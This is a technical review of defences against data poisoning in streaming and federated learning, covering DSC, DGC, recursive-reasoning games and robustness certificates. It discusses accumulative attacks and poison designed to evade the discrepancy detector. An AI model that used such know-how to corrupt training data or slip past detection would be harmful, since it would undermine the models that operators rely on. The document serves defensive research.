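A threshold that rises linearly can't work indefinitely. After 1,000 batches, $P$ on CIFAR-10 would be 20.5. If the current model were certain of a class, the checkpoint would have to give that class a probability of roughly one in a billion for the discrepancy to exceed the threshold, so the defence would almost never act. A long-running service would need to re-estimate the threshold or move to a newer checkpoint, and it would need trusted data to do either safely.

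### Accuracy on clean and poisoned streams

The main experiments use a ResNet-18, batches of 100 images and the accumulative attack from Pang and colleagues. The attacker poisons successive batches until the training loss passes a monitoring threshold, then sends the trigger batch. Zhu and colleagues compare DSC with standard training, gradient clipping and a baseline they call adversarial training (AT), which perturbs every sample. As explained earlier, it is unclear whether AT raises or lowers the loss.

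The table below gives the test accuracies reported by Zhu and colleagues. The models started at 86.3% on CIFAR-10, 94.6% on SVHN and 59.0% on CIFAR-100. The ± figures are standard deviations over repeated runs, and the clean results have none.

| Dataset and method | After 100 clean batches | Poisoned batches before trigger | Before trigger | After trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 84.4% | 1 | 75.7 ± 3.33% | 50.4 ± 5.03% |
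| CIFAR-10, clipping | 86.2% | 3 | 79.7 ± 0.25% | 75.1 ± 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10, AT | 77.2% | 3 | 80.1 ± 0.10% | 75.3 ± 0.26% |
| CIFAR-10, DSC | 84.7% | 3 | 81.2 ± 0.35% | 77.3 ± 0.58% |
| SVHN, standard | 93.4% | 3 | 85.4 ± 3.54% | 70.4 ± 9.16% |
| SVHN, clipping | 94.5% | 7 | 89.7 ± 0.06% | 88.3 ± 0.26% |
| SVHN, AT | 89.9% | 7 | 89.6 ± 0.21% | 88.7 ± 0.20% |
| SVHN, DSC | 94.7% | 9 | 89.9 ± 0.01% | 88.8 ± 0.26% |
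| CIFAR-100, standard | 55.8% | 3 | 42.9 ± 2.74% | 32.6 ± 2.84% |
| CIFAR-100, clipping | 60.2% | 4 | 49.8 ± 0.12% | 43.8 ± 0.29% |
| CIFAR-100, AT | 49.5% | 5 | 47.7 ± 0.25% | 44.4 ± 0.21% |
| CIFAR-100, DSC | 55.0% | 5 | 48.6 ± 0.91% | 45.4 ± 1.39% |

DSC has the highest average accuracy after the trigger on all three datasets, but its lead is clear only on CIFAR-10, where it beats AT by 2.0 points and clipping by 2.2, several times the reported spread. Its leads of 0.1 points over AT on SVHN and one point on CIFAR-100 are well within the spread. The CIFAR-10 model's final accuracy is still nine points below its starting accuracy.

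Zhu and colleagues write that DSC is consistently more accurate, both after the poisoned batches and after the trigger. This is wrong for CIFAR-100 before the trigger, where clipping scored 49.8% and DSC 48.6%. The model with clipping had been trained on one fewer batch by then, which may explain some of the difference.

DSC's strongest result is that selection avoids most of the harm from over-correction. On clean CIFAR-10 data, DSC scored 7.5 points higher than AT and slightly higher than standard training. Zhu and colleagues found that 28% of these clean samples still met the condition for correction, using the same threshold as in the attack. If the harm were proportional to the share of images corrected, DSC should have lost about two points against standard training. Stopping early probably keeps many of these unnecessary changes small. On CIFAR-100, 24% of clean samples met the condition,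 and DSC finished 0.8 points below standard training.

Clipping is still a better choice for many services. It beats DSC on clean data by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.2 on CIFAR-100. Zhu and colleagues attribute clipping's good performance on clean data to its smaller updates, which leave the model close to its starting point. Those small updates might be a disadvantage when the stream contains something new to learn, but these experiments use familiar datasets and don't test that.

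A rough calculation shows how the choice depends on the frequency of attacks. Suppose an operator expects a fraction $q$ of periods to end like the attacked runs and the rest like the clean ones. On CIFAR-10, DSC has the higher expected accuracy if

$$2.2\,q>1.5\,(1-q),$$

which requires $q$ to exceed about 41%. On CIFAR-100, where DSC gains 1.6 points under attack and loses 5.2 otherwise, $q$ would have to exceed 76%. An operator who fears one severe collapse more than a small permanent loss would weigh the two differently, but clipping already prevents most of the collapse.

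### Short attacks with different endpoints

Every attacked run in the table ends after fewer than ten poisoned batches. The nine batches in DSC's SVHN run contain only 900 images, whereas Pang and colleagues' federated attack used 1,000 batches to prepare the model. The results don't show whether DSC's errors would build up over that many batches.

The attack is also much less subtle than the one it follows. Pang and colleagues kept accuracy near 80% while preparing the model, and their altered images caused a single-step drop of at most about 12 points. Zhu and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 model lost 10.6 points to its first poisoned batch and another 25.3 to the trigger. Anyone monitoring accuracy would notice the first drop. The experiment therefore tests DSC against a fast, severe attack and provides less evidence of how it would handle a slow one designed to avoid attention.

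The final accuracies are hard to compare because the methods don't all face the same amount of poison. On SVHN, DSC had processed two more batches than AT or clipping when it was measured, so its accuracy may understate its protection. A longer run also isn't clear evidence of a better model, because correction lowers the loss on the training images. If the monitor uses the loss after correction, the loss will take longer to reach the threshold even if the model is deteriorating just as fast. Measuring every method's accuracy on unaltered test images after the same numbers of batches would show how well each one protects the model.

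### How much time selection saves

Zhu and colleagues timed the methods on an NVIDIA RTX 3090, a high-end consumer graphics card from 2020.

| Seconds per batch of 100 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.0206 | 0.0189 | 0.0198 |
| Gradient clipping | 0.0253 | 0.0314 | 0.0250 |
| AT | 0.3735 | 0.3732 | 0.3630 |
| DSC | 0.3241 | 0.2948 | 0.0689 |

DSC takes less time than AT on every dataset: about 13% less on CIFAR-10, 21% less on CIFAR-100 and 81% less on SVHN. It is much slower than standard training or clipping. On CIFAR-10 it takes almost 16 times as long as standard training, so the learner can process three batches a second instead of about 49. These figures contradict Zhu and colleagues' comment that DSC needs slightly more time than the other methods.

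The time saving on CIFAR-10 is probably small for the same reason as in early stopping, which is that a batch processed in parallel takes as long as its slowest image. If one image in 20 stays above the threshold until the step limit, a batch of 100 has a 99.4% chance of including at least one, so nearly every batch runs for the full number of steps. If only one image in 1,000 stays above it, the chance falls to about 10%. Clean discrepancies on SVHN are far below the threshold, which would explain why DSC is so much faster there.

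Each DSC step also takes more computation, because the checkpoint has to process the changed image again. By the earlier rule of thumb, an AT step takes two units and a DSC step takes three. On CIFAR-10, DSC adds 0.3035 seconds to a standard update and AT adds 0.3529. If time is proportional to computation, DSC takes about 57% as many sequential steps as AT, but the additional forward passes offset most of that saving. By the same estimate, DSC takes just under 10% as many steps as AT on SVHN.

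Zhu and colleagues don't give DSC's step limit, step size or budget in the paper, so we can only guess the time per step. They also don't report separate timings for clean and poisoned batches. The time for clean batches matters most for a service that is rarely attacked. An attacker might also be able to slow the service down by submitting images that keep the loop running.

### Sensitivity to the threshold

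Lowering the threshold protects against more poison but changes more clean images. Zhu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by varying $\mu$ with $\tau$ fixed at 0.02. The clean column shows accuracy at batch 8, and the poisoned column shows accuracy at batch 4, the last batch that all the poisoned runs reached.

| $\mu$ | Clean data, batch 8 | Poisoned data, batch 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 87.3% | 66.5% |
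| 0.5 | 87.1% | 81.2% |
| 0.4 | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| 0.3 | 86.7% | 81.0% |
| 0.1 | 85.7% | 81.0% |

Between 0.1 and 0.5, the setting makes almost no difference to protection. At 0.8, accuracy under attack is nearly 15 points lower. The main experiments use 0.5, the highest tested value that still protects the model. The tests include no values between 0.5 and 0.8, so they don't show where protection starts to fail. A cautious defender would choose a lower value. Lowering it to 0.1 reduces accuracy by 1.4 points over eight clean batches, but the loss could grow on a longer stream, as AT's result after 100 clean batches suggests.

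Zhu and colleagues also measured how many poisoned examples got past the check at three thresholds, whose values they don't specify. At the high threshold, the model had 87.1% accuracy and 87.5% of the poisoned examples got through. The medium threshold gave 83.7% and 37.5%, and the low one gave 80.8% and 12.5%. All the pass rates are multiples of one eighth, so they may come from as few as eight items, perhaps batches rather than images. Higher thresholds gave better accuracy but let more poison through, though the pass rates are too coarse for choosing a setting.

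### Sensitivity to the checkpoint

A threshold chosen for one checkpoint can fail with another. In the next table, the adjusted results use a threshold that Zhu and colleagues re-estimated for each checkpoint. All values are CIFAR-10 accuracies after the trigger is added.

| Checkpoint | Original threshold | Adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 77.1 ± 0.16% | 77.5 ± 0.23% |
| Epoch 20 | 77.3 ± 0.58% | 77.8 ± 0.22% |
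| Epoch 30 | 63.6 ± 3.39% | 76.8 ± 0.27% |

The checkpoint from epoch 30 is more similar to the current model, so the two disagree less, and many poisoned samples fall below a threshold set for an older checkpoint. Adjusting the threshold recovers 13 points. All three checkpoints then work about equally well, so matching the threshold to the checkpoint matters more than the checkpoint's age.

This complicates routine maintenance. Many services save new checkpoints and delete old ones, and an operator who replaced the reference model without adjusting the threshold could disable most of the defence without seeing any change on clean data. Zhu and colleagues list the need to set $P$ carefully as one of DSC's main limitations, because it creates extra analysis for operators. They also acknowledge that the method needs more work to handle offline poisoning, where no trusted phase supplies the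 checkpoint.

### Other training methods and weaker attackers

Of the adversarial training variants Zhu and colleagues tried, friendly adversarial training (FAT) came closest to DSC on CIFAR-10. It reached 76.2 ± 0.23% after the trigger, compared with 77.3 ± 0.58% for DSC and 75.3 ± 0.26% for AT. FAT therefore achieved about half of DSC's gain over AT without needing an old checkpoint or a discrepancy threshold. Zhu and colleagues don't report FAT's accuracy on a clean stream, where DSC has its largest advantage over AT. The other three variants did worse than AT, with TRADES reaching 72.5%, a margin-maximising method 71.4% and MART 68.4%.

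DSC's score also changes between experiments. In a test of three loss functions, it finished at 78.7% with ordinary PGD, 77.3% with the loss from TRADES and 79.3% with one based on the Carlini–Wagner attack, another standard method for making adversarial examples. Zhu and colleagues attribute these losses to the defence in their caption but to the attacker in their discussion. If the PGD case repeats the main experiment, the difference between 78.7% and 77.3% is more than twice the main result's standard deviation, so a two-point lead over AT looks less secure than the small ± figures suggest.

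They also tested an attacker who can't see the current model and makes the poison with an older version of it. DSC finished at 78.2% with the version from epoch 30, 78.9% with the one from epoch 20 and 79.7% with the one from epoch 10. The attack probably weakens as its model becomes outdated. Without results for an undefended model, we can't tell how much of the improvement is due to DSC.

### A version for federated learning

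A federated server receives only gradients, so it has no samples to correct. Zhu and colleagues therefore use Memorization Discrepancy to decide when to clip a gradient, and call the method Discrepancy-aware Gradient Clipping (DGC). They describe it as a preliminary exploration and don't explain which images the server would run through the two models. The server could use its own trusted data or ask each client to report a score, though a malicious client could report a false one.

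The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy during the accumulative phase.

| Poisoned steps | Standard training | Gradient clipping | DGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.65% | 84.88% | 84.87% |
| 100 | 69.96% | 84.27% | 84.31% |
| 300 | 69.36% | 81.78% | 82.13% |
| 500 | 69.23% | 78.95% | 79.84% |

Under attack, DGC's advantage over ordinary clipping grows from almost nothing at 100 steps to 0.89 points at 500. On clean data, both methods finish at 85.43%. The gain under attack is small and has no reported spread, but it is steady, and these runs are much longer than those in the main experiments.

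The comparison leaves out the trigger batch, where an accumulative attack does most of its damage, so models with similar accuracies at step 500 could differ greatly in how much that batch would harm them. Pang and colleagues' federated model seemed normal until its trigger batch arrived, even though the server was clipping gradients.

Attacks on federated learning have since become stronger. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2025) present PoisonedFL, an attack that coordinates malicious updates over many rounds. They report that it breaks eight leading defences on five datasets and outperforms seven earlier attacks. A new test of DGC would need to include such an attack and measure accuracy once the attack has had its full effect.

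### What followed

No independent replication or direct successor of DSC appears to have been published by October 2026, although a little-cited one would be easy to miss. Zhu and colleagues released their code, so another group could rerun the main experiments with longer attacks and equal numbers of poisoned batches.

AlphaGalileo's *Enhancing Poisoning Attack Mitigation in Federated Learning* (2026) describes another defence that uses a model's history. The defence, from a team led by Cong Wang, combines perturbation with records of past gradients. The team argues that existing defences handle long attacks poorly and make too little use of earlier gradients. Unlike DSC, this defence compares what clients have sent over time, so the server doesn't need their images.

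Hu and Duan change how the learner responds to the data instead of correcting the data itself. In their setting, an attacker who adds bounded noise to many tasks does the most harm by putting all the allowed noise in the direction to which the trained parameters are most sensitive. They propose reshaping the learner's penalty on parameter changes to reduce that sensitivity. The defender then doesn't need to identify poisoned samples, so there is no threshold to maintain and no risk of over-correcting clean images. The performance guarantees are again limited to linear models.

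## Attackers who adapt to the defence

A poisoning test measures how a model does against one attack. Another attacker may do more damage, so the accuracy the model keeps is only an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy. That limit can be far too high if the attack was designed without the defence in mind. Over the years, many defences against adversarial examples did well against existing attacks but failed once somebody designed an attack for them. Poison with entangled features later defeated min-max training in the same way.

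Relying on keeping DSC secret would be unwise, because its code is public and an accumulative attacker already has to read the model's current parameters. An attacker who has had that access for long enough could have copied the reference checkpoint when it was the current model.

### Poison that hides from Memorization Discrepancy

Zhu and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about Memorization Discrepancy and has the same reference checkpoint as the defender. To the accumulative attack they added a term that penalises a high discrepancy on the poisoned images. A weight sets how much the attacker values staying hidden. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, starting from 86.3%.

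| Weight on hiding | Before trigger | After trigger | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.4% | 51.3% | 30.0 |
| 0.05 | 80.9% | 59.9% | 21.0 |
| 0.1 | 80.9% | 69.8% | 11.1 |
| 0.2 | 80.3% | 74.9% | 5.4 |

Making the poison harder to detect also makes this attack much weaker. Zhu and colleagues explain that an ordinary adversarial example only has to fool a trained model. Many perturbations can do that, so the attacker can pick one that also evades a detector. Poisoned samples have to influence training in a particular way, which leaves the attacker fewer perturbations to choose from.

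However, all four rows are for standard training without a defence. They show what the attacker gives up by hiding the poison, but not how well DSC would work against it. Zhu and colleagues don't report the discrepancy scores of these images, so it is unclear how many would have fallen below DSC's threshold.

Suppose all of them did at the highest weight. DSC would then correct nothing, and the model would end at 74.9%, the same as with no defence. In the main experiments, DSC ended at 77.3% against an attacker who did not try to hide. Hiding would gain the attacker about two points, even though it makes the attack weaker. This comparison is rough because the undefended model was at 81.4% before the trigger in this test and 75.7% in the main experiments, so the two set-ups probably differ.

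The cause of the smaller drop is also uncertain. As written, the penalty favours training updates that bring the current model's outputs closer to the checkpoint's. It doesn't act directly on the score of the image that DSC is about to check. The checkpoint comes from clean training, so an attacker who pulls the model back towards it may undo some of their own damage. If so, the results overstate the conflict between hiding and doing harm. The test also covers only one way of hiding, at four weights and with no reported spread.

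### Poison made on an older checkpoint

In the experiment with poison made on older checkpoints, DSC finished at 78.2% to 79.7%. The trigger batch caused a drop of 3.5 points when the poison came from the epoch-30 model, 3.1 with epoch 20 and 2.8 with epoch 10, compared with 3.8 when the attacker used the current model.

The epoch-20 case is the most informative because DSC's reference checkpoint in the main experiments also comes from epoch 20. DSC relies on poison affecting the current model more than the older checkpoint, but here the attacker fitted the poison to the older model. DSC still finished at 78.9%, between the other two results, so the attack didn't expose any special weakness. The lack of an undefended comparison limits this result too.

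### A game between attacker and defender

One can model the attacker and defender together from the start, rather than designing a defence and then looking for attacks on it. *Recursive Reasoning-Based Training-Time Adversarial Machine Learning* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2022) treats every training step as a round of a game. The attacker perturbs the incoming minibatch, the defender perturbs it again, and the model trains on the result. The attacker wants the update to raise the loss on a clean validation set, and the defender wants the update to lower that loss.

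Chen and colleagues borrow their account of reasoning from behavioural economics. A level-0 player does nothing. A level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player responds to a level-1 opponent, and so on. Chen and colleagues tie the level to computation by letting a level-$k$ player use derivatives of up to order $k$ with respect to the parameters and with respect to the image.

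The level-1 defence is the exact reversal described earlier, done in one step, except that the budget limits the total (Euclidean) change instead of the change to each pixel.

At level 2, for very small budgets, the defender replaces the validation gradient $g_{\text{val}}$ with

$$g_{\text{val}}-\beta\,H_{\text{val}}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\hat{x},y;\theta),$$

where $\beta$ is the learning rate and $H_{\text{val}}$ is the table of second derivatives of the validation loss. This is approximately the validation gradient at the point where the update will land. A level-1 defender uses only the gradient at the point where the update starts.

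The difference matters when the step is too long. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model must learn that the output is 20 times the input. It starts with a slope of $-10$ and a learning rate of 0.2, and each player may change the input by 0.1. An input of 1.8 moves the slope to 28.9, overshooting the target of 20. The level-1 defender responds only to the need for a higher slope, so it increases the input to 1.9, which moves the slope to 33.3. The level-2 defender accounts for the overshoot and reduces the input to 1.7, which moves the slope to 24.7.

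The players approximate their best responses with PGD at higher levels and in real networks. The defender starts from the received image and repeatedly adjusts it to lower the expected validation loss, taking more steps at higher levels. As written, this loop uses the validation gradient at the current parameters, so it lacks the look-ahead that helped in the example.

The defender's loop also does not model the attacker. The attacker has already altered the image by the time the defender moves, so the defender only has to find the best correction for the image it receives. The attacker has to predict that correction, so it simulates the defender while choosing the poison. In practice, then, a higher level means a more thorough search for the defender and adaptation to the defence for the attacker.

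### How much the extra reasoning helps

Chen and colleagues trained small convolutional networks from scratch while the attacker altered every minibatch. On CIFAR-10, the attacker and the defender each had a budget of 2 in total change, equivalent to about 9 levels per pixel. The defender had 5,000 trusted images. The table shows mean accuracy on clean test images for some of the levels.

| Attacker | No defence | Level-1 defence | Level-2 defence | Level-4 defence |
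|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 71.1% | 74.0% | 75.4% |
| Level 1 | 17.1% | 55.3% | 55.9% | 56.3% |
| Level 2 | 14.9% | 51.1% | 53.5% | 55.9% |
| Level 4 | 12.8% | 48.6% | 52.1% | 55.3% |

An attacker who moves from level 1 to level 4 lowers accuracy by another 6.7 points against a level-1 defence, but by only one point against a level-4 defence. DSC lacks this kind of comparison, in which the attacker plans around a defence that is actually running.

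Most of the benefit comes from the first level. Averaged over all the attackers tested, a level-1 defence raises accuracy by 28 points, while moving from level 3 to level 4 adds about 1.5. Results varied by several points between repeated runs of the level-1 games, so the small differences between higher levels may be noise.

The defence also worked against attackers with a different goal, although the defender was still only trying to lower the overall validation loss. When the attacker tried to make the model give every image one chosen label, it succeeded on 78.1% of CIFAR-10 test images from other classes without a defence and 15.7% with level 1.

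The trusted images account for some of the accuracy. A network trained on those 5,000 images alone, with data augmentation, reached 51.8%. The level-1 defence reached only 48.6% against the level-4 attacker, so in that case the operator would have done better to ignore the incoming data. When Chen and colleagues trained on the corrected and trusted images together, with augmentation, accuracy was 56.7% against the level-1 attacker and 54.5% against level 4. The incoming data therefore added about three to five points.

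Other ways of using the trusted images did much worse. A diffusion model trained on them to remove the perturbations left accuracy at 19.8% against the level-1 attacker, barely above the result with no defence. The model was small and had little training data, so this result is weak evidence about purification with a large one.

On a two-class ImageNet task, the level-1 defence raised accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% even when there was no attack. Chen and colleagues explain that the corrections add information from the validation set to the training images, which in effect gives the model more data. This can also cause overfitting, which they saw on MNIST when they made the validation set much smaller and, to a slight degree, when they gave the defender a larger budget than the attacker.

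Hiding the model from the attacker gave limited protection. Without a defence, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to 15.8% when the attacker trained a local model and reused its perturbations, and to 17.1% when the attacker could read the real parameters. With a level-1 defence, accuracy was 60.9% under the local-model attack and 55.3% under the attack with access to the real parameters.

### What the game leaves out

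In theory, the number of PGD steps needed for a given precision grows exponentially with the level. The time axis on the published plots runs to about 0.6 seconds for a minibatch of 400 CIFAR-10 images, and to about 10 seconds for 100 of the larger ImageNet images. Even at level 1, a learner that computes the validation gradient on all 5,000 trusted images, as the formula requires, processes more than twelve trusted images for every image that arrives.

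The more serious gap for data streams is that both players are greedy, because neither knows the future minibatches. The defence, like the exact reversal, may therefore miss the preparation for an accumulative attack. Chen and colleagues leave to future work any strategies that plan several steps ahead.

### A guarantee against attackers who react

Experiments can only test attacks that somebody has thought of. A certificate is a proof that no attacker within stated limits can do more than a certain amount of damage. Most certificates for poisoning assume that the attacker alters a fixed dataset before training starts.

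Such a proof doesn't automatically cover an attacker who reacts. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) compares an attacker who must alter the source of the data in advance with one who sees the drawn samples and then alters them. Some learning problems can be solved without an attacker but not against the second kind, even if that attacker can only add samples. Separately, an attacker may know the training procedure. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) gives guarantees against attackers who know the architecture, initial parameters, data and settings. This knowledge would let them predict much of a training run without watching it.

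The certificate by Bose and colleagues covers an attacker who sees every previous update. At each step, the learner receives a poisoned point with fixed probability $p$, and otherwise a clean point from a fixed distribution. The attacker chooses the poisoned point from an allowed set. The certificate bounds the attacker's long-run average success, measured by a loss $\ell(\theta)$ on the learner's parameters.

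To calculate it, choose any function $\lambda(\theta)$ that puts a price on each state of the model, with a high price for states that leave the learner exposed later. If $\theta'$ is the state after the next update and $z$ the attacker's point, the attacker's long-run average cannot exceed

$$\sup_{\theta,\,z}\ \Big(\ell(\theta)+\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda(\theta')\big]-\lambda(\theta)\Big).$$

The expression in brackets is the damage in one round plus the expected change in potential. Over many rounds the potentials cancel, since the potential at the end of one round is the potential at the start of the next. The average damage therefore can't exceed the largest value the expression can take in a single round. By this measure, an attacker gains nothing by giving up damage now to prepare the model, because the potential already includes the effect of that preparation.

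### An example with one number

Suppose the learner estimates an average whose true value is 0. It moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new point. Clean points have a variance of 1, and 5% of the points are poisoned, with values anywhere between $-3$ and 3. The loss is the squared error.

| Attacker | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.053 |
| Always sends 3 | 0.095 |
| Always pushes the estimate further from 0 | about 0.11 |
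| Any attacker, certified limit with $\lambda(\theta)=6.6\,\theta^2$ | 0.124 |

The attack is stronger when the attacker adapts to the learner. The certificate shows that better adaptation can't make it much stronger, since the true worst case lies between 0.11 and 0.124.

Bose and colleagues do this for averages in 20 dimensions, using convex optimisation to find a good quadratic $\lambda$. Their defence adds random noise to each update, and they tune the shape of the noise on ten sample distributions. On 50 new distributions, they report a much lower error than with no defence. This result is puzzling because extra noise raises the limit in the one-number example for every quadratic $\lambda$ that gives one, and in their formula too the noise only adds to the limit. The experiment may show a benefit against the particular attacker they simulated, but the certificate doesn't explain it.

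### From linear classifiers to deep networks

Bose and colleagues certify a linear classifier for two classes. The attacker can insert any point of limited length with either label, so flipped labels are allowed. This gives the attacker far more freedom than making a small change to a real image. The defence is regularisation, a penalty that shrinks the parameters a little at each update, which limits how far poison can push them.

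The researchers use the certificate to choose the learning rate and the strength of this penalty. An operator can't calculate the certificate for a stream whose clean distribution is unknown, so the researchers tune the settings on related tasks. For example, they used pairs such as 4 and 9 or 3 and 8 to prepare for telling handwritten 1s from 7s. They poisoned 1% to 5% of the training points with single-step, multi-step and label-flipping attacks. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (a set of clothing images) and CIFAR-10, the loss under every attack stayed below the certified limit.

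A test on human feedback gave similar results. The learner used features from BERT, an older pretrained language model, to predict how helpful or correct a language model's answers were. Both the certificates and the simulated attacks showed that badly chosen settings left the learner open to attack. But the certificates cover only the linear model on top of BERT. BERT itself was fixed, and the certificates do not cover poison in its training data.

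The theorem holds for any update rule, including one for a deep network, but it is hard to compute the largest value over every possible setting of the parameters and every allowed poison point. With quadratic prices and a linear model, standard solvers can do this after some approximations, which loosen the limit. Nobody has a comparable method for the 11 million parameters of a ResNet-18. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) proves that even for a linear classifier, finding the exact robustness to changed training labels is NP-complete, so a fast method that always works is unlikely to exist.

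The certified setting also differs from the attack on DSC in that the clean data never drifts and the poison arrives at a fixed rate instead of filling whole batches. Like a regret bound, the certificate limits only the long-run average, so the classifier could still perform very badly for a short time. For the linear classifier, attacks show how much damage is possible and the certificate gives an upper limit, but DSC has been tested only against attacks. One attacker can reduce its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 77.3%, and no calculation rules out a much lower figure.

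### A proven cost of hiding

Hu and Duan also treat poisoning as a zero-sum game, against an attacker who knows the current model and the dataset. Their analysis of the defence that compares consecutive tasks resembles the hidden-poison test on DSC. If the ordinary noise in the data rarely takes extreme values, the defender can set a tight threshold, and an attacker must limit the poison to stay below it. Hu and Duan prove that the learner then still converges, provided the number of attacked tasks grows more slowly than the total number of tasks. This result covers any attack that stays below the threshold, whereas the DSC test covered only four settings of one attack, but the proof is for linear regression.
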